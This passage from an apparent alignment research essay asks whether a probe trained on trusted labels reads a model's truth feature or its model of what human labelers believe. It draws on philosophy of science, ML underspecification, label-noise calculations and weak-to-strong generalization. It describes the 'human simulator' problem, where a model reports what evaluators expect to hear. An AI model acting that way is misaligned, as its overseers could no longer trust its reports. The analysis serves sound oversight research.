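| Indifferent training strategy | Choice based only on the labels |

The reasoning behind Lemma 1 still applies with these substitutions. If probes for T and B both match every label, a procedure that might return any matching probe might return the one for B. This argument doesn't require causal diagrams or any claim about the model's goals. But it shows only that both probes remain possible, which is weaker than the earlier result that the labels don't change their odds.

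Indifference is also easier to defend for probes than for training methods. A training method probably has some bias, even if developers don't know what it is. But a researcher who compares two finished probes only by whether their answers match the labels has no basis for preferring one.

The analogy is less exact about which candidates exist. The theorem covers every possible agent, so the evaluation simulator is always among them. A particular network has only the features its training produced, so B might be missing or hard to read, and T might be missing too. Theorem 4.1 derives an accurate model from an agent's performance under many changes to its environment, but that model is a mathematical description of the agent's choices and needn't correspond to a direction in its activations. *structural proxies* raises the question of whether current AI systems even have a true model of the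 world from which they predict what people expect to hear.

If they do, a probe may succeed where training has failed. The evaluation simulator in Theorem 5.1 accurately models both the program and the engineer, and it reports the engineer's opinion because training rewarded this. Such a network might still contain T, even though its answers followed B. A probe would only have to find the right feature, whereas honesty training would have to change the network's answers.

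The theorem also leaves out evidence that the researcher has. In the paper's formal definition, the training data consist of distributions, policies, observable variables and rewards, but not activations, which a researcher can examine on any statement, labelled or not. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods, which study a network's internal workings, to provide feedback. Such evidence can also mislead, since *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy the consistency condition behind CCS.

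## Is this an old problem in science and statistics?

Much of this problem is old. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what to believe when several theories fit the same evidence, and machine-learning researchers have run into the same problem in their experiments. In most of these cases, researchers can hope to find new evidence that fits only one of the explanations. That is harder with T and B, because B is a model of the people who would examine the new evidence.

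### Duhem and Quine

Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the available evidence does not settle what to believe. The modern discussion begins with Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes two problems in his work.

*Holist* underdetermination arises when a prediction fails. Scientists never test a hypothesis alone, because they need many other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan,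 but it didn't exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory.

*Contrastive* underdetermination can arise even when every prediction succeeds, because another theory may fit the same evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists debated whether light was a stream of particles, which should travel faster in water than in air, or a wave, which should travel faster in air. Foucault's experiment showed that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that even if this refuted the particle theory, it wouldn't prove the wave theory, since light might be something nobody had yet imagined.

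W. V. O. Quine later extended these worries from physics to all knowledge. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. After a surprising experience, a person can choose which of many beliefs to change to make the web fit again.

T and B are a case of contrastive underdetermination, since both predict the labels correctly. The holist problem appears once the researcher starts using the chosen probe. If the probe marks as false a claim that every expert accepts, the researcher can't tell from that output whether the experts are wrong, the model is wrong, or the probe is reading something other than truth.

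### Theories that agree on every observation

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that some theories agree on everything anyone could ever observe. Philosophers call such theories empirically equivalent. For example, Newton believed that the universe as a whole was at rest, but his laws give exactly the same predictions if it is drifting at a constant speed.

A physicist can take no position on the speed of the universe and still keep the rest of Newton's theory. The researcher with two probes can't drop the disputed claim in this way, because the probes give different answers to the questions she cares about. T and B are not empirically equivalent in van Fraassen's sense, since they differ on whether a program is secure, and an attack on the program could show everyone which answer was right.

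Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected in 1991 that nobody can be sure that equivalent theories will stay equivalent. New instruments change what scientists can observe. Scientists also need auxiliary assumptions to derive predictions, and as these assumptions change, theories that agree today may come to disagree. Any judgment of equivalence therefore depends on the current state of science, and so does the set of questions people can label. Nobody can now label the claim that microbes live beneath the surface of Mars, but a drilling mission might change that.

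Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support, for example when one follows from a more general theory that other evidence supports. A well-tested theory of how networks learn could support one probe over another in the same way.

Philosophers dispute how often empirical equivalence occurs in real science. John Earman pointed out in 1993 that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever. Many reply that a few examples from highly mathematical physics are weak evidence about other theories. Philip Kitcher, for one, wanted critics to produce a serious rival before he would doubt a well-supported theory.

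In 1996 André Kukla described a way to construct a rival to any theory. In the rival, the world behaves as the theory describes whenever someone is observing it, and in some other specified way when nobody is, so no observation can tell the two apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such rivals as a version of Descartes's all-powerful demon, who could produce all our experiences without an external world. They raise doubts about everything, so they are not a problem specific to science.

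Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, makes the related complaint that a "rival" consisting only of a theory's observable consequences contains no competing account of what lies behind the observations.

B meets Kitcher's demand for a serious rival in a way that Kukla's invention does not. B looks rather like that invention, since it agrees with the truth wherever people can check and may depart from it elsewhere. But nobody had to contrive B to make it fit, because representing what people believe ordinarily helps a model predict human text. B also makes definite claims about questions that nobody can check.

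### Is the tie permanent?

Underdetermination is permanent if no possible evidence could decide between the competing theories, and transient if today's evidence doesn't but later evidence might. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2001 that transient underdetermination is enough to cast doubt on current theories if it keeps recurring. Physics moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported a later theory that nobody had yet thought of. Stanford infers that today's evidence probably supports unconceived alternatives too.

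The tie between T and B is permanent if the only evidence is trusted labels from a fixed group of people and B models those people accurately. If any observation counts as evidence, the tie is transient, because events may settle a question on which T and B disagree.

The tie may also recur. Suppose engineers build a better testing tool and find a flaw in a program everyone had thought secure. They can now label the program correctly, and their label differs from what the feature for engineers' earlier beliefs predicts. But the model may have another feature for what engineers with the tool would believe, which predicts the new label as well as T does.

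The predictions of rival scientific theories don't change when observers learn something new. The particle theory implied that light would travel faster in water, and it still implied this after Foucault measured the speed. But a feature that represents what the current labelers would conclude gives a different answer once they learn something new. This is the main way the pair T and B differs from the rival theories in most of the philosophical literature. The difference exists only if the model keeps track of what the better-informed labelers would believe, and a particular network may not.

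Stanford himself was concerned with theories nobody has conceived. That concern applies here too, because a researcher who has narrowed her list to T and B has ruled out only the other candidates she thought of. A third feature might match all the labels and differ from both T and B.

### Grue and quus

In 1955, Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of rules that match in every past case, using the made-up word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, an emerald first examined in 2101 will be blue rather than green.

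Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean "blue if examined before 2100, and otherwise green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have already used in many successful predictions, and so to favour "green" over "grue". This gives little help in choosing between T and B, because people have long made predictions both from what is true and from what informed people believe.

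Saul Kripke described a similar rule for arithmetic in 1982. He defined "quus" as a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all their past sums fit both rules, but for 68 and 57 addition gives 125 and "quus" gives 5.

Kripke asked what makes it a fact that she meant "plus" all along, not how an onlooker could guess her next answer. Her past answers don't make it a fact, and neither does her tendency to give certain answers in future, since people also tend to make mistakes. His imagined sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. The researcher's problem is milder. If a network contains both T and B, there is a fact about which is which, but the researcher doesn't know it.

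With "grue" and "quus", people can also test the cases where the rules give different answers. They can wait until 2100 and dig up an emerald, or ask the woman to add larger numbers. But T and B give different answers only on questions that the labelers cannot answer.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

In the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam argued that the truth of a set of sentences does not fix what their words refer to. His argument uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies whether sentences are true or false under different interpretations.

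We can reinterpret the sentence "The diamond is in the vault" by pairing the diamond with an egg in the kitchen and every other object with itself. "The diamond" now refers to the egg, and "is in the vault" applies to anything whose partner is in the vault. The egg's partner is the diamond, so the reinterpreted sentence is true exactly when the original was. If we reinterpret all other words in the same way, every sentence in the language keeps its truth value, so no list of true sentences can show that the words now refer to different things.

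A commentator on ARC's report makes a similar argument about reporters. A reporter needs an interpretation of the predictor's internal computation that makes the training answers true, and there may be many. Logicians have known since Gödel's work around 1930 that any consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. A reporter could therefore predict what its human teacher would say and construct an interpretation under which those answers count as true. This would technically be translation, but people would learn nothing from it that they didn't already believe.

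Putnam's swap would not mislead a researcher who only wants yes-or-no answers, because it leaves every answer unchanged. T and B, however, give different answers outside L, so they are closer to interpretations that agree only on the labeled sentences, like those the imitating reporter constructs. Putnam's argument therefore supports the claim that fitting the labels isn't enough, but its strongest conclusion, that even all the truths together would not fix reference, is much stronger than the T and B problem requires.

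### Underspecification in machine learning

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google did much to spread the term "underspecification" in machine learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they note that researchers had already documented the phenomenon well. Their contribution was to show how often it makes a system behave unpredictably outside its training conditions.

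One of their illustrations is a simple model of an epidemic. β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D.

We can estimate this difference from the first weeks of data, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early data. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. Data on how long patients stay infectious would help tell the two cases apart because they measure D directly, while more precise counts from the same weeks would barely help.

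D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was nearly the same across copies, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7% and varied more than twenty times as much, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

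They found the same pattern in BERT, an early language model. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version twenty times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. The correlation between a network's treatment of an occupation and the share of women who work in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and networks that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble one another.

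These networks could use either the wording of a sentence or a stereotype to resolve a pronoun, much as a probe could read either T or B. Any English speaker can write a sentence in which the stereotype points to the wrong person, and can say who the right person is. D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests" of this kind. But a stress test for T and B would need questions that informed people get wrong, and a source other than those people for the correct answers.

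Later work has traced more of the variation to pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 pretraining runs that differ only in their seed. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining error generalised well after fine-tuning, about as many as one would expect from 27 runs picked at random. Runs that never generalised fit the fine-tuning task as well as those that did. Scale may reduce some of this variation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that the predictions of larger models with different seeds grew similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did.

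But even perfect agreement between networks would not solve the researcher's problem, because she is choosing between two features of a single network. If every training run produced the same T and the same B, she would still face the same choice in every network.

Recent studies of network internals come closer to her situation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small networks and finds many different circuits that each reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) studies steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In two models and for five traits, many clearly different vectors had the same effect, so a vector's success doesn't show that its direction represents the trait. The paper leaves open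 whether more constraints could single out one direction.

### When the data contain no labels

A related problem arises when the researcher has no labels at all. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks a single property of the input, such as the size or brightness of an object in a picture. Many researchers hoped that networks could learn such representations from unlabeled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the learning method and the data (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2018).

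A simple case shows why. Let size z₁ and brightness z₂ vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Define two blends,

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The blends are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Picking u₁ and u₂ at random and computing size and brightness from them produces the same images, equally often, as picking size and brightness directly. The images alone therefore give a method no basis for recovering the properties rather than the blends. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinitely many images would not help. The theorem extends the example to two or more independent properties and to distributions other than the bell curve.

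Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and regularisation strength (a setting that controls how strongly training favours disentanglement) together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to pick good models without labels. Settings that worked best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, even with the same measure of success.

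The theorem has the same form as the argument about T and B, since in each case two candidates give the observed data the same probability. But labels would help in Locatello's case, because anyone can see how large an object is and label it. The researcher choosing between T and B already has labels that people can check, and they fit both candidates. Both problems require some assumption beyond the observed data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes the general trade-off, in which results that leave fewer alternatives open usually require stronger assumptions.

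### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

In science, the most familiar assumption of this kind is that the simpler theory is more likely to be true. Some preference like this seems unavoidable, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. These curves differ on where the next point will fall, so a scientist who gave them all equal weight could not predict it.

Statistics gives two further reasons to prefer simpler theories. A curve with many adjustable parameters will fit the random errors in the data along with the underlying pattern, so it tends to predict new points worse. A flexible theory also has to spread its probability over more possible results. If one theory allows only the observed result, and another gives equal probability to ten results including that one, the observation favours the simpler theory by a factor of ten. Quine went further and held that preferring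 simple, familiar and wide-ranging theories is part of what it means to follow the evidence.

Critics answer that simplicity may only make a theory easier to use. Van Fraassen regarded it as a practical virtue, a reason to work with a theory but not to believe it. Goodman's example suggests that simplicity depends on vocabulary, since "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter statement for someone who grew up with "grue". Astronomers also twice tried to save Newton's theory with the modest proposal of one extra planet, which was right for Uranus and wrong for Mercury. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues* argues for using actual cases from scientific practice to judge what such virtues can settle, which seems more promising than a general rule.

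Neither statistical reason applies to T and B, because they predict new labels from L equally well and gave the existing labels the same probability. Simplicity could therefore affect the choice between them only through the researcher's prior odds.

Even there, simplicity would play a different role than it does in science. Particle and wave theories were competing descriptions of light, so a physicist could ask which was more likely to be true. T and B may both exist in the network, so the researcher has to ask which one a given probe reads. Knowing that R1 reads the simpler feature would help only if the researcher also had reason to think that networks represent truth more simply than human belief.

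## What happens when labelers make mistakes?

If a labeler sincerely believes a mistaken label and the model of informed human belief (B) predicts it, that label favours B over the truth feature (T). The two otherwise fit the labels equally well, and even a few such mistakes can outweigh a strong prior preference for T.

### A thousand labels, twenty of them wrong

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 labels, of which 20 are wrong. She expects no candidate to match every label, so she assumes a noise rate of 2%. Each candidate then assigns a probability of 0.98 to the label it predicts and 0.02 to the opposite label. T always predicts the true answer. B predicts the labeler's answer, and we assume for now that it does so perfectly, including the mistakes.

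On the 980 correct labels both candidates give 0.98, so those labels provide no deciding bits. On each wrong label B gives 0.98 and T gives 0.02, which provides

log₂(0.98 / 0.02) = log₂ 49 ≈ 5.6 bits

in favour of B. Twenty such labels provide about 112 bits and multiply the odds of B against T by about 6 × 10³³. A researcher who started out thinking T a million times as likely as B would still end up choosing B.

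Real models do not predict people this well. Suppose instead that B predicts only 12 of the 20 errors and also predicts 5 that the labeler didn't make.

| Labels | T matches? | B matches? | Bits in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 975 correct labels that both predict | yes | yes | 0 |
| 5 correct labels where B predicts a mistake | yes | no | −28 |
| 12 wrong labels that B predicts | no | yes | +67 |
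| 8 wrong labels that neither predicts | no | no | 0 |
| All 1,000 | | | +39 |

The net difference of seven labels, about 39 bits of evidence, still multiplies the odds of B by almost 700 billion. If B had predicted as many imaginary errors as real ones, the labels would have provided no evidence either way.

Labels can also count against T when the labeler is right and the model is wrong. Suppose the model's own estimate is wrong on ten of the correctly labelled questions, but the model correctly predicts the labeler's answers. Those ten labels add 56 bits of evidence for B, bringing the total to about 95.

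Both effects occur because a label records what the labeler believes. Where T and B give different answers and B predicts the labeler accurately, the label matches B, whichever is correct. T fits a label better than B only where B mispredicts the labeler.

### Systematic errors and random slips

The eight wrong labels that neither candidate predicted behave like random slips, such as a click on the wrong button. They count equally against both candidates, so they don't affect the choice between them. Systematic errors, however, follow a pattern that a model can learn.

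*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes one such pattern in the answer keys of tests for language models. Many keys treat a quantity that changes by a constant percentage as if it changed by a constant amount. Suppose a $20,000 car loses 10% of its value each year. After three years it is worth 20,000 × 0.9³ = $14,580, but a labeler with this misconception would subtract $2,000 a year and accept $14,000. A model trained on enough of these mistakes can predict which wrong answers labelers will accept on similar questions.

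B can gain on T even from errors to which it assigns a probability below 0.5. Suppose labelers get 30 out of 100 questions of a certain type wrong, with no further pattern. B assigns the wrong label a probability of 0.3 on each question, while T still assigns it 0.02. B gains about 117 bits on the 30 wrong labels and loses about 34 on the 70 correct ones, for a net gain of about 83 bits, even though T and B give the same yes-or-no answer to all 100 questions. By contrast, Theorem 5.1 of Friedl and colleagues covers only mistakes that the agent expects the evaluator to make.

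If the researcher knew about this type of question, she could give T a noise rate of 30% on those questions, and the gap would disappear. But if labelers got most of them wrong, the same adjustment would make her readout of T predict the wrong answers, which would make it a model of the labeler.

*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) provides some evidence on how predictable human errors are. It compares the probabilities that language models give to wrong options in multiple-choice questions with how often students choose those options. The correlations are moderate, and smaller models match the students about as well as larger ones. Since the comparison uses the models' own answer probabilities, it may understate how well a feature that represents what students believe could predict their mistakes.

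### Errors in expert answer keys

Trusted labels come from questions that people feel confident about, but confident experts make mistakes too. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by experts for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, a total of 42% of the original 350. Some faults may have been in the questions rather than the answers, so the share of wrong answers may be lower.

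Other expert-written tests have similar trouble. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) estimates that expert reviewers disagree with 15.4% of the answers in its public set, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes a systematic check and revision of the exam that still left some questions disputed.

Most questions that people can label are much easier than these, but easier material also contains errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong answers in the key to a high-school statistics exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. Cleaning may also miss errors. Using the method in *Fantastic Bugs*, an expert found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed. By comparison, 20 errors in 1,000 labels is a modest assumption.

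### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor?

The calculation shows which candidate the labels favour, but a training method may not follow the labels all the way. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI with small models in place of human labelers. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

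(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and a student trained on correct labels 80%, the share is 0.5. If the student copied its supervisor perfectly, the share would be 0.

On 22 language tasks with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered only about a tenth.

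The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they copied some mistakes. When the gap in size was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment raised the recovered share on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but the researchers could identify that moment only with correct labels. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate them.

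This last finding may not carry over to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models may not have learned features useful for imitating a small network, whereas future models will probably have prominent representations of human behaviour. The strong models may have had a T for each task but no readily available B.

They therefore tested what happens when imitation is easy. In one experiment, the supervisor was a linear probe that could use only some of the activations, and the student was a probe that could use all of them. The student could reproduce every answer the supervisor gave, and it was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to a restricted supervisor's labels. The student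 was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the errors were added, so training averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

In another experiment, every prompt included a sentence that gave the supervisor's label as the speaker's opinion. The average recovered share fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This is an extreme case, because the student could read the label in the prompt, while a model would have to compute what a human labeler believes. But the experiment suggests that students generalise badly when they have an easy way to predict the supervisor.

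Burns and colleagues also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovered share on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. However, when the prompt contained the supervisor's label, the average share with this term was 4.6%, and results varied widely between tasks.

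Later work has tried to explain when students avoid copying their supervisors' errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show in a simple mathematical model that a student can learn easy features from its supervisor and rely on its own pretraining for harder ones. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training the student too long, because it will overfit to the weak labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates complementary knowledge, where the student and supervisor know different things, as a possible explanation. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most earlier studies assumed clean data, although supervisors and their data often share systematic biases.

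*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a more exact account for students that learn linearly. Such a student inherits the labelers' errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, the labelers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. By this account, having a B makes matters worse because it lets the student represent the labelers' systematic errors.

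Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data is not always enough to determine whether training on a supervisor will help. They construct two situations that have the same inputs, supervisors and students and differ only in the true answers. Training on the first supervisor raises the student's squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A researcher with enough clean labels could tell the situations apart. These labels come from the same population of questions on which Li and Cai measure the student's error, but the researcher choosing between T and B can get clean labels only for questions in L.

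### How many errors can the researcher afford?

In an appendix to their report on ELK, Christiano and colleagues accept that the human simulator could copy any systematic mistakes in the labels and so achieve a lower training error than the direct translator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, had considered this a serious obstacle for powerful systems, because the best predictor of which button a person presses will include a model of that person.

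ARC gave labelers' mistakes lower priority because even perfect data might produce the human simulator, so the training method would probably have to change anyway. A new method with an inductive bias towards the direct translator would also tolerate a few errors. Christiano and colleagues call this allowance the margin of error.

We can measure the margin in deciding bits. Suppose a theory of how networks learn gives the researcher 30 bits in favour of T before she looks at any labels. Each error that B predicts counts 5.6 bits against T, so her 30 bits outweigh a net five such errors but not six. Five errors are 0.5% of a thousand labels but only 0.0005% of a million, so she can tolerate a higher error rate if she needs fewer labels.

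ARC's appendix makes the same point about training. If the reporter needs only 10,000 examples, the labelers' error rate only needs to be well below one in 10,000. But some ways of reducing the data needed could favour the human simulator, for instance if the reporter learned faster by reusing the predictor's model of people.

Errors also count for more when the researcher expects fewer of them. If she assumes one error in a billion labels, a single error that B predicts counts for log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits, and uses up her whole margin.

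### Filtering, voting and forgiving losses

One remedy is to keep only the labels people are most confident about. ARC suggests comparing each of the reporter's answers with an alternative and penalising the reporter's answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse. An AI critic could also point out how the person might be mistaken, so that the person withholds doubtful judgments. Christiano and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy for a system that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude. But the critic must itself be trustworthy, and people can check only the warnings they understand.

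Burns and colleagues tested a filter that kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when only about 60% of the labels were correct, but it stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Such a filter can remove uncertain guesses, but it can't remove mistakes the labeler is confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using a model's internal activations to judge which weak labels to trust. This may work better than using stated confidence, but nobody can read a human labeler's activations in this way.

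Consensus among labelers works well against random errors. If three people each make independent errors 5% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. But if 80% of people share a misconception, a majority of three will endorse it about 90% of the time. Voting therefore removes random errors, which did no harm to T, and makes shared errors easier to predict. Christiano and colleagues recommend using labelers who are likely to make different mistakes, which helps only where their mistakes do differ. A stricter rule would drop every question on which anyone dissents, but it would still keep any error that all the reviewers shared. It would also discard more questions. In the health-related sample from *Humanity's Last Exam*, counting a single dissenter raised the disagreement rate from 18% to 25%.

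Noise-robust losses reduce the penalty for contradicting a label. If the researcher in the earlier example raised the noise rate from 2% to 10%, each error that B predicts would add 3.2 bits to its lead instead of 5.6, and its seven-label lead would shrink from 39 bits to 22. No noise rate below 50% would reverse the lead. At 50% the lead would disappear, but the labels would also stop ruling out any other candidate. Burns and colleagues tried such a loss and found no improvement over the standard one. Adding random noise to the labels made it harder for students to imitate the supervisor, especially early in training, but did not improve their final performance.

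A small and very clean set of labels seems the most promising of these remedies for choosing a probe. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a set of 50 labels has a 95% chance of containing no errors. Such a set would also rule out almost any unrelated feature, but some features that resemble T would still match every label. A feature that agrees with the truth on 95% of labelable questions has about an 8% chance of matching all 50.

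### Why perfect cleaning only restores the tie

The researcher may also recheck labels that look suspicious. Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for training examples that strongly influence a reporter's answers to questions on which the direct translator and the human simulator disagree. The researcher could then recheck those examples or throw them out. *Beyond Accuracy* describes a simpler version for exam keys. Its researchers reviewed every question that at most one model had answered "correctly". They found the two wrong answers in the keys this way, but most of the other flagged questions were simply hard or depended on images or other questions.

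With two probes, the researcher can go directly to the labels on which they disagree. In the first example, where B predicts the labeler perfectly, these are the 20 wrong labels. If she discards them, both probes match the remaining 980 labels equally well, and B loses its 112-bit lead.

If she corrects them instead, T matches all 1,000 labels and B still predicts the 20 old mistakes, so T now leads by 112 bits. This only rules out a feature for what the labelers believed before they rechecked their answers. The model may also represent what they believe afterwards, and a probe for that belief would match all 1,000 corrected labels too, and so tie with T.

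Even this tie requires the model to be right about every question in the set. If its estimate is wrong on ten questions that the labelers answered correctly, those ten labels still favour B by 56 bits, and cleaning the data won't change that because the labels are already correct.

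## Whose belief, and how well informed?

When labelers correct a mistake, the corrected labels rule out a feature that tracks what they used to believe, but not one that tracks what they believe now. There are therefore many possible human-belief features, one for each kind of person and state of knowledge. B(h, i) denotes the model's estimate of whether a person or group h would believe a statement, given information i and enough time to use it. The pair (h, i) is the feature's information index. Better-informed labelers can rule out more of these features, but not the one that predicts their own current beliefs.

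### Which labels rule out which beliefs

Let K(h, i) be the set of questions that h, with information i, answers confidently and correctly. One belief feature ranks above another if its set strictly contains the other's. In the SmartVault, a typical person who watches the footage can answer fewer questions than a security expert. The expert can answer fewer than a colleague who has learned from the vault's operator which trick he played. An expert with help from AI systems also ranks above an unaided one. Humanity after centuries of further inquiry would rank above them all, provided the inquiry recovered everything the others knew.

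This is only a partial order, because two sets can each contain something the other lacks. For example, a geologist and a cardiologist each know things the other doesn't. It may also be impossible to rank the expert who knows the operator's secret against the expert with AI help, since the AI systems may not discover the secret.

Suppose that all the labels come from level i and are correct, so every labelled question lies in K(i). A belief feature at level i or above answers all of these questions correctly, so the labels can't count against it. Any other belief feature is wrong or unsure about at least one question in K(i), and a label for that question counts against it. The table applies this rule, assuming that the labels include such questions, that the model knows the answers, and that it predicts each group's beliefs accurately.

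| Source of the labels | Typical person | Expert | Expert with operator's secret | Expert with AI help | Humanity after long inquiry | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical person | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Expert | out | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Expert with operator's secret | out | out | stays | out, unless the AI finds the secret | stays, if the secret left traces | stays |
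| Expert with AI help | out | out | out | stays | stays | stays |
| Humanity after long inquiry | out | out | out | out | stays | stays |

Nobody can collect the labels in the bottom row. The best labels in the table that people can collect come from AI-assisted experts, and two belief features still fit those labels as well as T does.

Pooling labels from several groups doesn't rule out the last rival either. If geologists label the questions about rocks and cardiologists label those about hearts, a feature that represents what the relevant specialist would say matches every label. Christiano and colleagues similarly combine everything that people with different knowledge understand into one "human" model, and they don't think the details of the combination matter.

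### How far apart are experts and other people?

On hard questions the gap can be wide. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the human results on GPQA, a test by Rein and colleagues with 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding questions they later judged flawed. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, even though they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

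The hardest part of the test, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. Suppose a model knows the answers and its truth feature, T, gives each of them a probability of 0.98. If a feature for skilled non-experts gives each correct answer a probability below 0.5, every label provides at least log₂(0.98/0.5) ≈ 0.97 bits of evidence in favour of T, and the whole set provides more than 190 bits.

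The same labels cannot separate T from a feature for expert belief, because Diamond includes a question only if both experts answered it correctly. This filter makes the labels trustworthy, but it also makes expert belief match them. The labels support T only in a model that knows the science. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the test came out, though later models have done much better.

The experts' errors on the full test suggest that someone can be better informed than they are. Each question's writer had an answer in mind that other experts in the field often missed, much as an operator knows about a trick that observers overlook.

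### What did geologists believe in 1925?

"Expert belief" is still too vague for an index, because experts disagree. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener correctly proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united against the idea, which they called unscientific, while their European colleagues were more receptive. Even "American geologists" isn't quite specific enough, since Reginald Daly of Harvard defended drift. A model of informed belief in 1925 would have to give different answers for Daly and for most other American geologists.

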